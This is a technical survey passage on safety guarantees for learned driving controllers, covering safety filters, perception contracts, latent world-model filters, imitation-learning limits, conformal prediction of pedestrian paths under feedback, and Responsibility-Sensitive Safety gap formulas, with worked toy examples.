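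A professional driver tried to drive out of a corridor 6.8 metres wide on a closed test area. The car stayed inside in every session, with accelerations of about 1 g and speeds of up to 20.8 m/s. While the car was moving, the safety filter changed the driver's command 84% of the time. In simulation, a racing controller that drove too fast for the tyres left the track in every trial without the filter and in none with it, even on layouts absent from the training data.

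This is probably the strongest evidence so far that such filters work on real cars near the limit of grip. But Sahin and colleagues call their learned certificate uncertified. They also judged whether the car was inside the boundary by its centre of gravity, so the outer wheels could have been nearly a metre outside without counting as a violation.

### Does a filter make any controller safe?

Wabersich and Zeilinger present their filter as a way to apply any reinforcement learning algorithm "out-of-the-box". The word "any" is mathematically justified, because the safety proof depends on everything in the loop except how the controller chose its action.

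A safety filter's reliability depends heavily on the model's error bound, for example when the model includes tyre friction. In simulations by Sahin and colleagues, the car stayed on the track when the assumed friction was within about 0.10 of the true value. With a true value of 0.92 and an error of 0.20, it left the track in 40% of trials if the filter assumed too little grip and 43% if it assumed too much. On a more slippery surface, with a true value of 0.72, assuming 0.92 raised the failure rate to 73%. Sahin and colleagues also tested a real car on dry pavement, where 0.92 was correct, but varied the assumed friction only between 0.80 and 1.00, so these tests didn't reach the errors at which the simulated car failed.

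Assuming less grip than the road provides isn't always cautious, as the 40% figure shows. It is better to check a range of friction values. A filter that used the worst case within a ±10% band had no violations when the band was centred on the true friction. On unfamiliar tracks, it made the car about 3% slower at a friction coefficient of 0.92 and 8% slower at 0.6. These slowdowns are modest, but the band must still contain the friction of the next patch of road, which may be icy.

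The filter also has to work from an estimate of the state. If the toy car's measured offset is 0.3 with an error of up to 0.05, the real offset may be 0.35, and for b = 1 the weakest permitted steering changes from −0.1 to −0.2. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) notes that predictive filters typically require the full state, and proposes one that works from partial measurements. Sahin and colleagues had a dual-antenna satellite receiver with inertial sensors on an open test area, but a road car in a tunnel has worse information. A filter that checks only distances to detected obstacles also does not protect against undetected ones.

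A safety filter also needs correct actuator limits. The test car's steering can turn at most 0.6 radians per second, so going from full lock on one side to the other takes nearly 1.8 seconds. Sahin and colleagues therefore made the steering angle part of the state instead of assuming that it can change instantly. A filter may also need the same actuator to satisfy several limits at once. In one F-16 test, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to avoid the restricted area. A level turn at that angle requires 3.9 g, so almost none of the 4 g limit was left for pulling away from the altitude floor.

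Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem that permits but penalises small violations of the constraints, always has a solution, and steers the state back to where the original filter works. In the toy plant with b = 1, a filter that aims to stay within 0.45 can recover from a push to 0.47, since full steering brings the state to 0.44. After a push to 0.52, the state moves further away, to 0.54, even under full steering, so no change to the optimisation can help.

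The computation also has to finish on time. *Physical AI* lists control deadlines and a fallback for failed optimisation among the requirements for a safety filter. If the filter misses one step and the toy car doesn't steer, the car's offset doubles. The car must therefore have been within 0.25 of the centre to remain recoverable, so tolerating one missed step halves the certified interval.

A related problem is that a safety proof in continuous time may not hold for a controller that updates at intervals. The F-16's blending rule is safe in theory because the backup takes over gradually as the margin approaches zero. In the toy plant, suppose the driver steers outwards at 0.5 and the backup steers inwards at 0.5. At x = 0.45 with β = 10, the blended action is only −0.11, and the car jumps to 0.79 in one update. A real aircraft moves much less between updates, but engineers still need to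 show that the updates are frequent enough.

A safety filter guarantees safety but not convergence, even when all its assumptions hold. For example, with b = 1 and the unstable controller u = −4x from the first section, the filtered car can weave between offsets of 0.1 and −0.2 forever. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, add separate conditions to predictive filters that guarantee convergence, and demonstrate them on a driver assistance task.

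### When stopping isn't safe

A predictive filter needs a terminal set, and shielding needs a backup controller. For a road car, stopping is the obvious choice for both. Hsu and colleagues explain that standing still without touching anything is a safe state if the surroundings are static, but the surroundings on a road are not.

Stopping is often a reasonable fallback in slow traffic but a poor one on a motorway. A driver travelling at 30 m/s, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend hides a car stopped in the lane until the driver is 80 metres away, the driver hits it at about 22 m/s, or 79 km/h. At 5 m/s on a quiet street, the same driver needs less than 10 metres. Stopping on a level crossing or in front of a fire station is a bad idea at any speed.

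Pulling over first would be better in many of these places, but it requires a gap in the next lane, a free shoulder and sensors good enough to find both. If the car is stopping because its sensors have failed, it may not be able to pull over safely. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it began to pull over. An investigation that Cruise commissioned found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Staying where it was would have been safer, but the software chose its fallback based on that mistake.

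Excessive caution also causes problems. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype cars that took the off-ramp because they couldn't find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway. If a filter assumes that other drivers may do anything physically possible, almost no state in traffic is recoverable. The filter has to assume some limit on their behaviour, such as the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances. For a stopped car, that means assuming that the drivers behind can see it and have room to brake.

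Hsu and colleagues tie such assumptions to the *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that engineers designed the system for. A company could restrict its cars to roads where stopping is acceptable at every point, or it could certify a specific refuge, such as a lay-by, before a car enters each stretch of road. The second option resembles a predictive filter whose terminal set moves along the road. After any failure that the designers want the car to survive, it must still have enough working sensors, steering and braking to reach the next refuge.

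## Controllers that act on camera images and learned world models

A filter that certifies every offset up to 0.5 helps only if the car can measure its offset accurately. Most of the proofs so far assume an exact measurement or a known limit on the measurement error. In many automated cars, a neural network estimates the position from camera images, and no data sheet gives a limit on the network's error.

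Suppose the network reports x + e when the true offset is x. With u = −1.5(x + e), the toy plant x⁺ = 2x + u becomes

x⁺ = 0.5x − 1.5e.

If |e| never exceeds 0.05, the car ends up within 0.15 of the lane centre, by the same argument as for gusts. But a bound on |e| is harder to justify than a bound on wind, which has physical limits, because a network that misclassifies a tar seam as a lane marking can be wrong by a whole lane.

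Such errors also last, because a tar seam stays in view for many frames. A constant error of 0.05 holds the car at an offset of −0.15, while independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 would give the offset a standard deviation of 0.087. Averaging over recent frames reduces independent errors but not a constant one.

The error can also depend on the state. If the network's estimate is always 60% of the true offset, the loop becomes x⁺ = 1.1x and the car slowly leaves the road, even though the error is at most 0.004 on test images taken within 0.01 of the centre.

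Tuning the estimator more closely to the recorded errors can make the control loop less robust. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) proved this trade-off between accuracy and robustness in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*. An estimator that minimises the mean squared error under the learned noise statistics tends to do badly when the real camera's statistics differ. More varied training data makes the loop more robust but limits its accuracy in normal conditions.

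### A guarantee close to the training images

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which the closed-loop system stays in states where its perception network is accurate. The paper assumes a known linear plant and an image that depends only on the state. The network's error is at most R₀ at the training points. Within a radius r of a training point, the error grows by at most S per unit of distance from that point.

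This gives two inequalities, each of which needs the other:

error ≤ R₀ + S × distance from the training data

distance ≤ D + M × error

D is how far the car would stray from the training data with perfect perception, and M is the loop's largest amplification of perception errors. Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

distance ≤ (D + MR₀)/(1 − MS),

provided that MS is below 1 and the result is at most r. The theorem states this as M(S + R₀/r) ≤ 1 − D/r. The perception error is then at most (SD + R₀)/(1 − MS). (The printed theorem leaves out the factor S in front of D, which is harmless only if S is at most 1.)

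For the toy car with u = −1.5y, where y is the reported offset, M is 3. Suppose the car starts at the lane centre, which is in the training set, and there are no gusts, so D = 0. With R₀ = 0.02, r = 0.2 and S = 0.2, the left side is 0.9, so the condition holds. The car stays within 0.15 of the centre and the network's error stays below 0.05. With S = 0.25, the left side is 1.05, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

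Dean and colleagues describe a class of loops for which the requirement MS < 1 can't be relaxed. In the toy car, for example, an error of −x/3 has slope 1/3, so MS is exactly 1 and the loop becomes x⁺ = x. Raising the gain to 2 lowers M to 2, its minimum for controllers of the form u = −ky, so no such controller can tolerate every error with a slope of 0.5.

To estimate S, engineers take extra images around each training point and record the steepest error slope, Ŝ. The true slope could be higher between the samples, so they add a margin:

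S ≤ Ŝ(1 + ε/τ) + Lε/τ.

ε is the spacing of the samples, and L limits how fast the error can change between any two nearby states. The bound assumes that the steepest slope occurs at least τ away from the training point. For Ŝ = 0.15, ε = 0.002, τ = 0.05 and L = 1, the bound is 0.196. Nobody has measured L or τ, so the bound depends on an assumption about smoothness, like the norm bound for Gaussian processes. As with the earlier grids, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

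The experiments used synthetic images of a moving circle and dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. In CARLA, the team tried a small neural network trained on about 30,000 images and a visual-odometry system that matches each image against about 200 stored ones. Over 200 runs for each setting, the controllers that met the robustness condition stayed near the training data, while standard controllers drifted away until perception failed.

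The experiment supports the mechanism, but the simulated vehicle moved like a point mass along one fixed route. The assumption about images is also much harder to satisfy in traffic. A lorry in the next lane changes the image without changing the car's offset, so the state has to include the lorry's position, and the training images have to cover variation in that position.

### Perception contracts

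Engineers can also work out how much perception error the closed loop can tolerate. They state this limit as a *perception contract*, a bound on the estimation error that is sufficient to prove the loop safe. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) traces the idea to work on safe abstractions of learned perception modules.

Suppose the toy car must stay within 0.25 of the centre. The next offset, 0.5x − 1.5e, has to lie in the same range, which holds if

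|e| ≤ (0.25 − 0.5|x|)/1.5.

The contract allows the network's estimate to be off by up to 0.167 at the centre but only 0.083 at the edge. The direction of the error also matters. At x = 0.25, an estimate that is too high by 0.25 is harmless because it only makes the car steer back harder, but one that is too low by more than 0.083 violates the contract.

The control engineer proves that the car stays in its lane if the perception network meets the contract, and the perception team has to show that it does. If someone retrains the network, only the second step needs repeating. But that step usually still relies on sampled images, so passing the test doesn't prove that the network always meets the contract. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) uses a barrier function that allows for uncertainty about the state in this kind of pipeline.

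### A verified taxiing network

To check all the images, a network verifier must be given a description of those that can occur at each position. A box of pixel values is unsuitable because nearly every image in it is visual noise that no camera would record.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using runway images from a flight simulator. They trained a second network, a *generator*, to produce a plausible image from the aircraft's state and a few extra numbers that represent variation in appearance. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with only a handful of inputs, which existing verifiers can handle. The team could then prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre.

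The proof covers only the images the generator can produce for the states that Katz and colleagues checked. If no training image showed a wet runway or a parked fuel truck, the generator has not learned to produce one, and the verifier never tests the controller on it. Katz and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the set of plausible images the generator captures. They measured this from samples, so the guarantee for the real aircraft depends on an empirical estimate of how well the generator represents its camera images.

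### Planning in a latent state

The systems discussed so far estimated a quantity that an engineer had chosen, such as the offset. In a latent world model, like those Tian and colleagues tested, training determines what the latent state z contains. A network called the *encoder* computes z from an image.

The latent state z need not contain the car's offset x. Suppose the camera image shows both x and a brightness s that halves at each step as the sun sets, but the encoder keeps only z = s. The latent model z⁺ = 0.5z is then exact, and V(z) = z² falls by 75% at every step, so it passes any verifier. But V does not constrain the offset, which follows x⁺ = 2x + u. Without correct steering, the car leaves the road while V converges to zero.

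Ordinary training could plausibly produce an encoder like this, because the usual objective rewards an encoder for making the next latent easy to predict, and an unstable offset is harder to predict than a fading light. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) cites a result by Toso and colleagues that an encoder can minimise this objective while discarding every unstable mode of the system.

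To guarantee where the car ends up on the road, the engineer needs a bound linking the latent state z to the car's real offset x from the centre. If |z| ≥ m|x| for some m > 0, a small z implies a small x. The engineer also needs a bound on the latent model's error. If the real latent state follows z⁺ = 0.5z + d with |d| ≤ 0.01, then |z| ends up at most 0.02. With m = 0.1, the car ends up within 0.2 of the centre. An encoder that compresses the offset more strongly has a smaller m and gives a weaker guarantee.

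Barrier functions need similar links. According to Mootz and colleagues, Lutkus and colleagues showed in 2025 that a latent barrier keeps the real system safe if it keeps a margin proportional to the error of the latent dynamics. A further margin has to cover states that the encoder can't tell apart. Suppose fog makes offsets of 0.3 and 0.6 look the same, and the safe limit is 0.5. A certificate based on the offset 0.3 has a margin of 0.2, but the true offset could be 0.3 larger, so the certificate doesn't guarantee safety. Computing either margin requires the true state, which a camera-based system doesn't have.

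### Safety filters on latent states

Researchers have built latent safety filters partly because some failures are hard to express as limits on a state. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built one so that a robot arm could pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. They trained a world model on recordings and a classifier on images labelled as failures. They then ran the Hamilton–Jacobi recursion inside the world model, using reinforcement learning because the latent state is too large for a grid. The filter predicts the next latent state and switches to a learned recovery policy if that state's value falls below a hand-chosen threshold.

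The first test measured how much performance the filter loses by using a latent state instead of the true state. It used a simulated car with three state variables, for which the exact answer can be computed on a grid. The filter misclassified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its recovery policy saved the car from 240 of 250 starting states that an exact controller could save, compared with 246 for a learned filter given the true state.

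On the real arm, a deliberately bad policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled some in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The filter still worked when the bag was a different colour or the table was covered with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills with two other kinds of sweets, whose bags were stiffer. The encoder may have recognised the new bags as bags, but the model had not been trained on how they move.

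Nakamura and colleagues say their implementation lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) defines the value function for a given dynamics model, so the filter's safety assessments hold only for that model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can hallucinate where it lacks data, so the filter may be least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

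A later design, *AnySafe* (2025), lets a user specify the failure at run time by supplying an image of it. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025) examined whether the filter's value function could also serve as a barrier function, which would correct actions smoothly instead of switching. They found that current training methods produce value functions unsuited to this, partly because the training data come from the recovery policy, so the values are inaccurate for the ordinary actions that the filter has to judge.

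Mootz and colleagues used a statistical bound in place of the missing proof. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a maze containing a block that only the camera can detect. A filter gives each proposed push a danger score and brakes if the score is too high. To set the threshold, they took 598 pushes known to be hazardous and chose the 11th lowest score. The filter then misses a new hazard from the same distribution with a probability of at most 2%. This method, called *conformal calibration*, gives a valid bound for any score, but a poor score makes the filter brake on many safe pushes.

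They compared three latent states: the planner's own, one from a world model whose training also included the safety labels, and one from a separate encoder trained only on those labels.

| Latent state used by the filter | Safe pushes refused | Accepted hazards among those caused by the block | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| planner's own | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| trained jointly | 32% | 12% | 32% |
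| separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of all hazards, as calibrated. But the first accepted 15% of the hazards due to the block because its latent state contained almost no information about the block. Moving the block changed that latent state by about a hundred-thousandth of the usual distance between scenes. Most hazards came from the walls, so the overall rate stayed low despite these errors. A road car's overall rate could likewise be low even if its filter missed many hazards involving cyclists.

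Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision with a wall or the block. The filter with the separate encoder cut the collision rate to about 7%, although the planner hit the walls less often with the other two filters. The results come from one maze and one world model.

The 2% bound applies to each hazardous proposal separately, so the risk accumulates over a run, as with any per-step guarantee. The calibration also used random pushes, whereas a planner searches for actions that its model predicts will work well. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to planned actions for future work.

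### Learning to drive by imitation

Some policies don't plan. In *imitation learning*, engineers record an expert's actions and train a network to reproduce them. The network's small errors lead it to states the expert never visited, where its errors may be larger.

If the imitator's loop is incrementally stable, disturbances fade. For a loop such as x⁺ = 0.5x with u = −1.5x, a result in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) limits the extra cost to 7 times the imitation error on the expert's own trajectories, however long the drive. But someone who doesn't know the plant can't check that the imitator's loop is stable.

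Their main theorem shows how bad this can get. It allows a plant that is stable by itself, and also with the expert in charge, and an expert whose actions vary smoothly with the state. The learner has only recordings. If its policy is also smooth, with at most some added noise that doesn't depend on the state, then for some plant and expert in the family the extra cost after H steps is at least a constant times

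min{1.05ᴴ ε, 1/(ML²)}.

ε is the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's trajectories, and L and M are upper bounds on the slope and curvature of the learner's policy. At ten steps per second, the factor 1.05ᴴ reaches about 130 after ten seconds. The second term caps this growth at a level that is lower for policies that can change more sharply.

The proof uses a pair of plants with two states and two actions. With one choice of their parameter, the first states follow

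plant 1: x⁺ = 1.5x + 0.75y + u₁

plant 2: x⁺ = −0.875x + 0.75y + u₁.

In plant 1, y⁺ = −0.75x + u₂, and in plant 2, y⁺ = u₂. Both plants settle without control input. The expert for plant 1 uses u₁ = −1.5x − 0.75y, and the expert for plant 2 uses u₁ = 0.875x − 0.75y. If every recording has x = 0, the two experts look identical, and the recordings determine only the −0.75y term of u₁.

The learner still has to choose some response to x, say u₁ = ax − 0.75y. An error in x is then multiplied at each step by 1.5 + a in plant 1 and by a − 0.875 in plant 2. Stability requires a to lie between −2.5 and −0.5 in plant 1 and between −0.125 and 1.875 in plant 2, so no choice works for both. Even a = 0 fails in plant 1, because copying the expert's response to y removes the coupling that kept the plant stable. In the full proof, a small unavoidable error elsewhere in the task pushes x away from zero.

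The theorem applies to any method that learns from such recordings, including offline reinforcement learning with a known cost function. In the experiments on such a system, the closed-loop cost rose during training while the error on held-out recordings fell. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy because they did not destabilize the plant, which is stable on its own.

This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that any particular driving policy suffers from it. The most direct remedy is to vary the demonstrations. If some recordings in the example had x ≠ 0, the learner could tell which expert it was watching. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are spread widely enough, ordinary imitation has an error bound that grows only in proportion to H. Adding noise to the expert's actions can provide this spread. In an older method called DAgger, the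 expert shows what to do in the states that the learner reaches.

Two popular techniques also helped in their simulations. *Action chunking* predicts several actions at once and executes them without taking a new observation. A *diffusion policy* samples its actions from a learned distribution whose shape can depend on the state. Chunking did best, probably because the plant's own stability damps errors during each chunk. It is therefore a poor choice for the toy plant, where an error grows by a factor of 256 during an eight-step chunk.

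For plants that are unstable without the expert, a separate theorem gives growth of 2ᴴ whatever kind of policy the learner uses. The theorem requires many state variables, around 30 for a horizon of 20 steps, so it doesn't apply to the toy plant. But it implies that recordings alone aren't enough for some unstable plants.

### End-to-end driving models

An *end-to-end* driving model is a network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns camera images into a path or into steering and pedal commands. It combines the difficulties described in this section, because it may not produce a separate estimate of the car's position that a contract could bound, and much of its training may be imitation.

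Researchers have proved little about such policies. In 2019, Dean and colleagues knew of no safety or performance guarantee for the end-to-end methods they reviewed, and *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* made the same criticism of purely data-driven vision policies in 2022. The 2026 overview by Schoellig and colleagues lists "none intrinsic" as the guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning. For imitation learning, it lists only the satisfaction of limits, which engineers obtain by adding a margin for the network's error or projecting its output onto permitted actions.

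These statements about research methods don't show what any individual company has proved about its own cars. To give a meaningful guarantee, a developer would at least have to specify the plant model, the set of scenes covered and the perception error allowed in them. A claim that the network passed a very large number of test drives is a different kind of evidence from such a guarantee.

The most realistic guarantee today is probably for a safety filter placed after the model, because the filter's proof doesn't depend on how the model selects its action. But the filter still has to detect the obstacle, and if it uses the same latent state as the model, it can miss the same obstacles, as happened with the block in the maze. A filter with its own encoder avoids that weakness, and one with its own radar or lidar could also detect obstacles that the camera images don't show.

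## Forecasts of road users who react

A radar can measure where a cyclist is now, but a safety filter also depends on where she could be in three seconds. Engineers can forecast her path and allow for past forecast errors, or they can assume limits on her speed and acceleration and prepare for every movement within those limits. Theorems support both approaches, and each theorem depends on an assumption about how other people behave.

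### A bound from past errors

*Conformal prediction* uses past forecast errors to bound the next one. Mootz and colleagues used it to set the threshold of their maze filter. Suppose a predictor forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and engineers measure its error on 99 recorded pedestrians who were not in the training data. If a new pedestrian comes from the same source, the predictor's error for her is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors. There is a 95% probability that it is among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 recorded errors. That recorded error, say 0.8 metres, is the bound.

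In general, with K recorded errors and a permitted failure probability δ, the bound is the pth smallest error, where

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

If p is larger than K, there is no finite bound. The argument holds for any predictor, although a bad one gets a large bound. It does assume that the recorded and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely.

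The 95% is an average over possible sets of recordings. Some sets of 99 pedestrians give a bound that is too small, and with about one set in 40 the bound holds for fewer than 90% of new pedestrians. This percentage varies less between larger sets.

A planner needs bounds for many future steps at once. The simplest way to cover 20 steps jointly is to allow each a failure probability of 5%/20 = 0.25%, because the probability that any step fails is at most the sum. Then p is no larger than K only if (K + 1) × 0.0025 is at least 1, which requires at least 399 recorded paths. With exactly 399, the bound for each step is the largest error recorded at that step. Engineers could instead score each path by its largest error over all 20 steps. Nineteen paths are then enough, but the bound is equally wide at every step, including the first, where the forecast is still accurate.

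### Planning around the bounds

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) builds conformal bounds on forecast error into MPC. The planner forecasts each pedestrian's path with a neural network and keeps the car away from each forecast position by the required safety distance plus the bound for that step. A pedestrian whose actual position is within the bound is then at least the safety distance from the car. Because the car observes everyone again and replans after each step, the proof needs only the bounds for one step ahead. With probability at least 1 − δ, the car maintains the safety distance throughout the episode.

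The theorem assumes that the planner finds a permitted plan at every step, but no terminal set guarantees this. If the forecasts are very uncertain, the regions around the pedestrians can block every path, and the robot stops moving. Roboticists call this the freezing problem.

In the first experiment, a robot moved among three simulated pedestrians, with 2,000 recordings for calibration, 20 steps and δ = 5%. The forecasts stayed within their bounds at all steps in 498 of 500 test cases (99.6%). This is well above 95%, probably because a forecast that is wrong at one step tends to be wrong at the next, while the sum of probabilities counts these failures separately.

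The second experiment used a junction with four pedestrians in the CARLA simulator. In 100 runs of 30 seconds, the car came too close to a pedestrian only once, but the theorem doesn't quite cover this result. The team split the 5% over 30 steps, but a run has 60 steps at two plans per second, so the same sum gives 10% for a whole run. They also used the smallest bound found at any time for each forecast length, and let the planner break the distance limit at a penalty because the simulated car didn't move exactly like its model. The pedestrians followed recorded paths, so they couldn't react to the car.

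### What 95% means in traffic

If an episode lasts 30 seconds, an hour of driving contains 120 episodes, and a 95% guarantee permits an average of six failures an hour. Most would be harmless, since a pedestrian who leaves the predicted region rarely walks into the car. Still, human drivers have only one fatal accident per million hours, according to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). Limiting failures of the bound to that rate would require at least 120 million calibration episodes, or a million hours of recording.

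As with the hazards in the maze, a bound can have a low overall failure rate and still fail every time in one kind of case. If a child runs after a ball in 4% of episodes, and the bound fails in all of those and in 1% of the others, its overall failure rate is 4.96%, which still meets the target.

### When the plan changes the pedestrians

Lindemann and colleagues explicitly assume that the car's movements don't change how pedestrians walk. They consider this approximately true when the car drives conservatively.

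A small example shows what can happen otherwise. A car passes pedestrians who walk along the kerb, and the planner leaves an extra margin of r metres around each forecast path. Suppose that 95% of pedestrians stay within

q(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r

metres of the forecast, because people swerve less when the car stays further away. The engineers collect their calibration data with a careful human driver who leaves r = 2, and they measure q = 0.2. The planner therefore leaves a margin of 0.2. Pedestrians react to a car that passes so close, and the true 95% bound is now 1.1. The engineers made no statistical mistake, but their data describe pedestrians near a different driver. This is a distribution shift that the car causes itself, and more recordings of the careful driver wouldn't reveal it.

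Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured the effect in simulation. Three vehicles crossed each other's paths, and each planned with conformal bounds from a single calibration on 1,000 recordings. The bounds were meant to miss at most 10% of positions but missed 40.4%. In a test with two vehicles, only one of which used the bounds, the bounds were too conservative. They missed 0.3% of positions against a target of 15%, and the vehicle using them was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck.

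### Recalibrating until the margin settles

The obvious repair is to record the pedestrians again around the new planner, recalibrate, and repeat. This procedure is itself a feedback loop, with the margin as its state:

r⁺ = q(r).

In the example, the margins after r = 2 are 0.2, 1.1, 0.65 and 0.88, and they converge to 0.8. This is the loop's fixed point, since a margin of 0.8 leads to errors of 0.8. Each round halves the distance to it. If people react more strongly, with q(r) = 1.76 − 1.2r, the fixed point is still 0.8, but the margins after r = 0.9 are 0.68, 0.94 and 0.63. They swing further from the fixed point each round, as the car does under u = −4x.

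Binny and Dixit prove more generally that repeated recalibration converges to a unique fixed point from any start if the product of two constants, L_MPC and L_CP, is below 1. L_MPC limits how much everyone's paths change when the margin changes, and L_CP limits how much the conformal bound changes when the paths change. The idea comes from *performative prediction*, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues developed in 2020 for forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict.

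The conditions are stricter than they look. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions. This is plausible if every pedestrian changes course a little, but not if a few change course a lot. Suppose the forecast error is zero for 96% of pedestrians and one metre for the rest, so the 95% bound is zero. If another 2% change course by a metre, the average change is 0.02 metres, but the bound rises to one metre. The other constant is hard to keep small when the car switches abruptly between plans, such as from waiting for a pedestrian to passing in front of her.

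Binny and Dixit also smooth the updates by moving the margin only a fraction γ of the way to its new value. With γ = 0.5, the margin in the steep example settles quickly, going from 0.9 to 0.79 and then 0.801. Smoothing can't help if caution makes people less predictable, for instance because a hesitant car tempts some pedestrians to step out. If each extra metre of margin adds 1.2 metres of error, even a small step toward the new value moves the margin away from the fixed point.

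With three vehicles and four rounds of recalibration, the bounds missed 11.0% of positions, against a target of 10%. When the team also retrained the predictor in each round, the bounds missed 7.1%, and 97% of runs succeeded, up from 88.5% with a single calibration. But when the team kept recalibrating without retraining, the bounds began to change again, so the apparent fixed point was unstable.

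The safety guarantee applies only once the loop has settled. In the kerb example, the margins of 0.2 and 0.65 were too small for the pedestrians who met them. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a company could hardly run this procedure on public roads.

### Allowing for the reaction in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give a guarantee for every round. Suppose the engineers know that changing the margin by one metre changes people's deviations by at most κ metres. After measuring a bound q with the current margin r, they choose the smallest next margin that satisfies

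r⁺ ≥ q + κ|r⁺ − r|.

If q is smaller than r, the solution is r⁺ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ). The table compares this rule, with κ = 0.6, to plain recalibration for pedestrians who follow q(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r.

| Round | Plain margin | Margin needed | Margin with κ = 0.6 | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

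The cautious rule always leaves enough room, but this guarantee depends on the assumed value of κ. If the engineers had assumed κ = 0.2, the first new margin would have been 0.5 when pedestrians needed 0.95.

The theorem also needs a first margin that is certainly safe. In the theory, the car carries out a fixed sequence of actions in each episode without replanning. A separate result shows that the margins converge if κ is below 1/3. The 1/3 limit comes from rounds in which the margin has to grow. With exact measurements, a margin that starts too large shrinks to the fixed point for any κ below 1.

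Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated car and pedestrian with a 90% target. The margin settled near 0.78 and the bounds held as often as required. Under plain recalibration, almost every path left its predicted region in the early rounds. These misses were less dangerous than they sound because the simulated pedestrian always moves away from the car. In a second test, a drone flew among five others with κ = 0.6, which is outside the range of the convergence theorem, but its margin still shrank from 8 metres to about 1. Every method they compared, including the naive ones, avoided all collisions because the other drones had learned to keep clear, so the test gives little evidence about whether the extra caution was necessary.

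For real pedestrians, κ is the weak point. Someone at the kerb decides either to cross or to wait, and a slightly slower car can change her decision, which changes her position by several metres. A κ large enough to allow for this leaves the car barely moving, while a smaller κ is wrong for the people who matter most, those deciding whether to cross.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses similar sensitivity bounds for teams of robots and describes two alternatives. Off-policy methods reweight each recorded case by how much more or less likely it would be under the new plan. This can't work for a manoeuvre that no driver in the recordings tried. Adaptive methods adjust the bound while the system runs and guarantee a long-run average error rate. Because the bound widens only after an error, a car could meet that average even if its bound failed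 for every child who ran into the road.

### Forecasts that take the plan as an input

A predictor can also take the car's candidate plan as an input and forecast how people would respond to it. The planner then takes these responses into account when it compares plans. For example, the car can edge into a gap on a busy road when the predictor forecasts that someone will let it in. A planner without such forecasts might wait indefinitely. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write that these interactive methods perform better in practice but lack safety guarantees.

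Recordings don't show what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. Suppose human drivers speed up past a waiting pedestrian only after she has waved them on. If the data don't include the wave, the predictor learns that pedestrians wait when cars speed up. A planner that searches for the fastest plan will then accelerate towards a pedestrian because the model predicts that she will wait. This is the model exploitation that Tian and colleagues observed, but here the model's error is about a person. To tell whether speeding up causes pedestrians to wait, engineers need recordings in which the car varied its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian, and safety limits how much it can vary.

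### Assumed limits in place of forecasts

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, replaces a forecast of what the car ahead will do with an assumed limit on how hard it can brake. It requires a gap large enough for the worst case. The safety proof still holds if a driver reacts unexpectedly to the automated car, as long as he stays within the braking limit.

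Suppose the rear car drives at v_r and the front car, at v_f, suddenly brakes with its maximum deceleration B. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond and in the worst case accelerates at a until then. It covers v_rρ + ½aρ² and reaches the speed v_r + aρ. Then it brakes with a deceleration of at least b. The required gap is the rear car's total stopping distance minus the front car's:

d = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

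or zero if this is negative.

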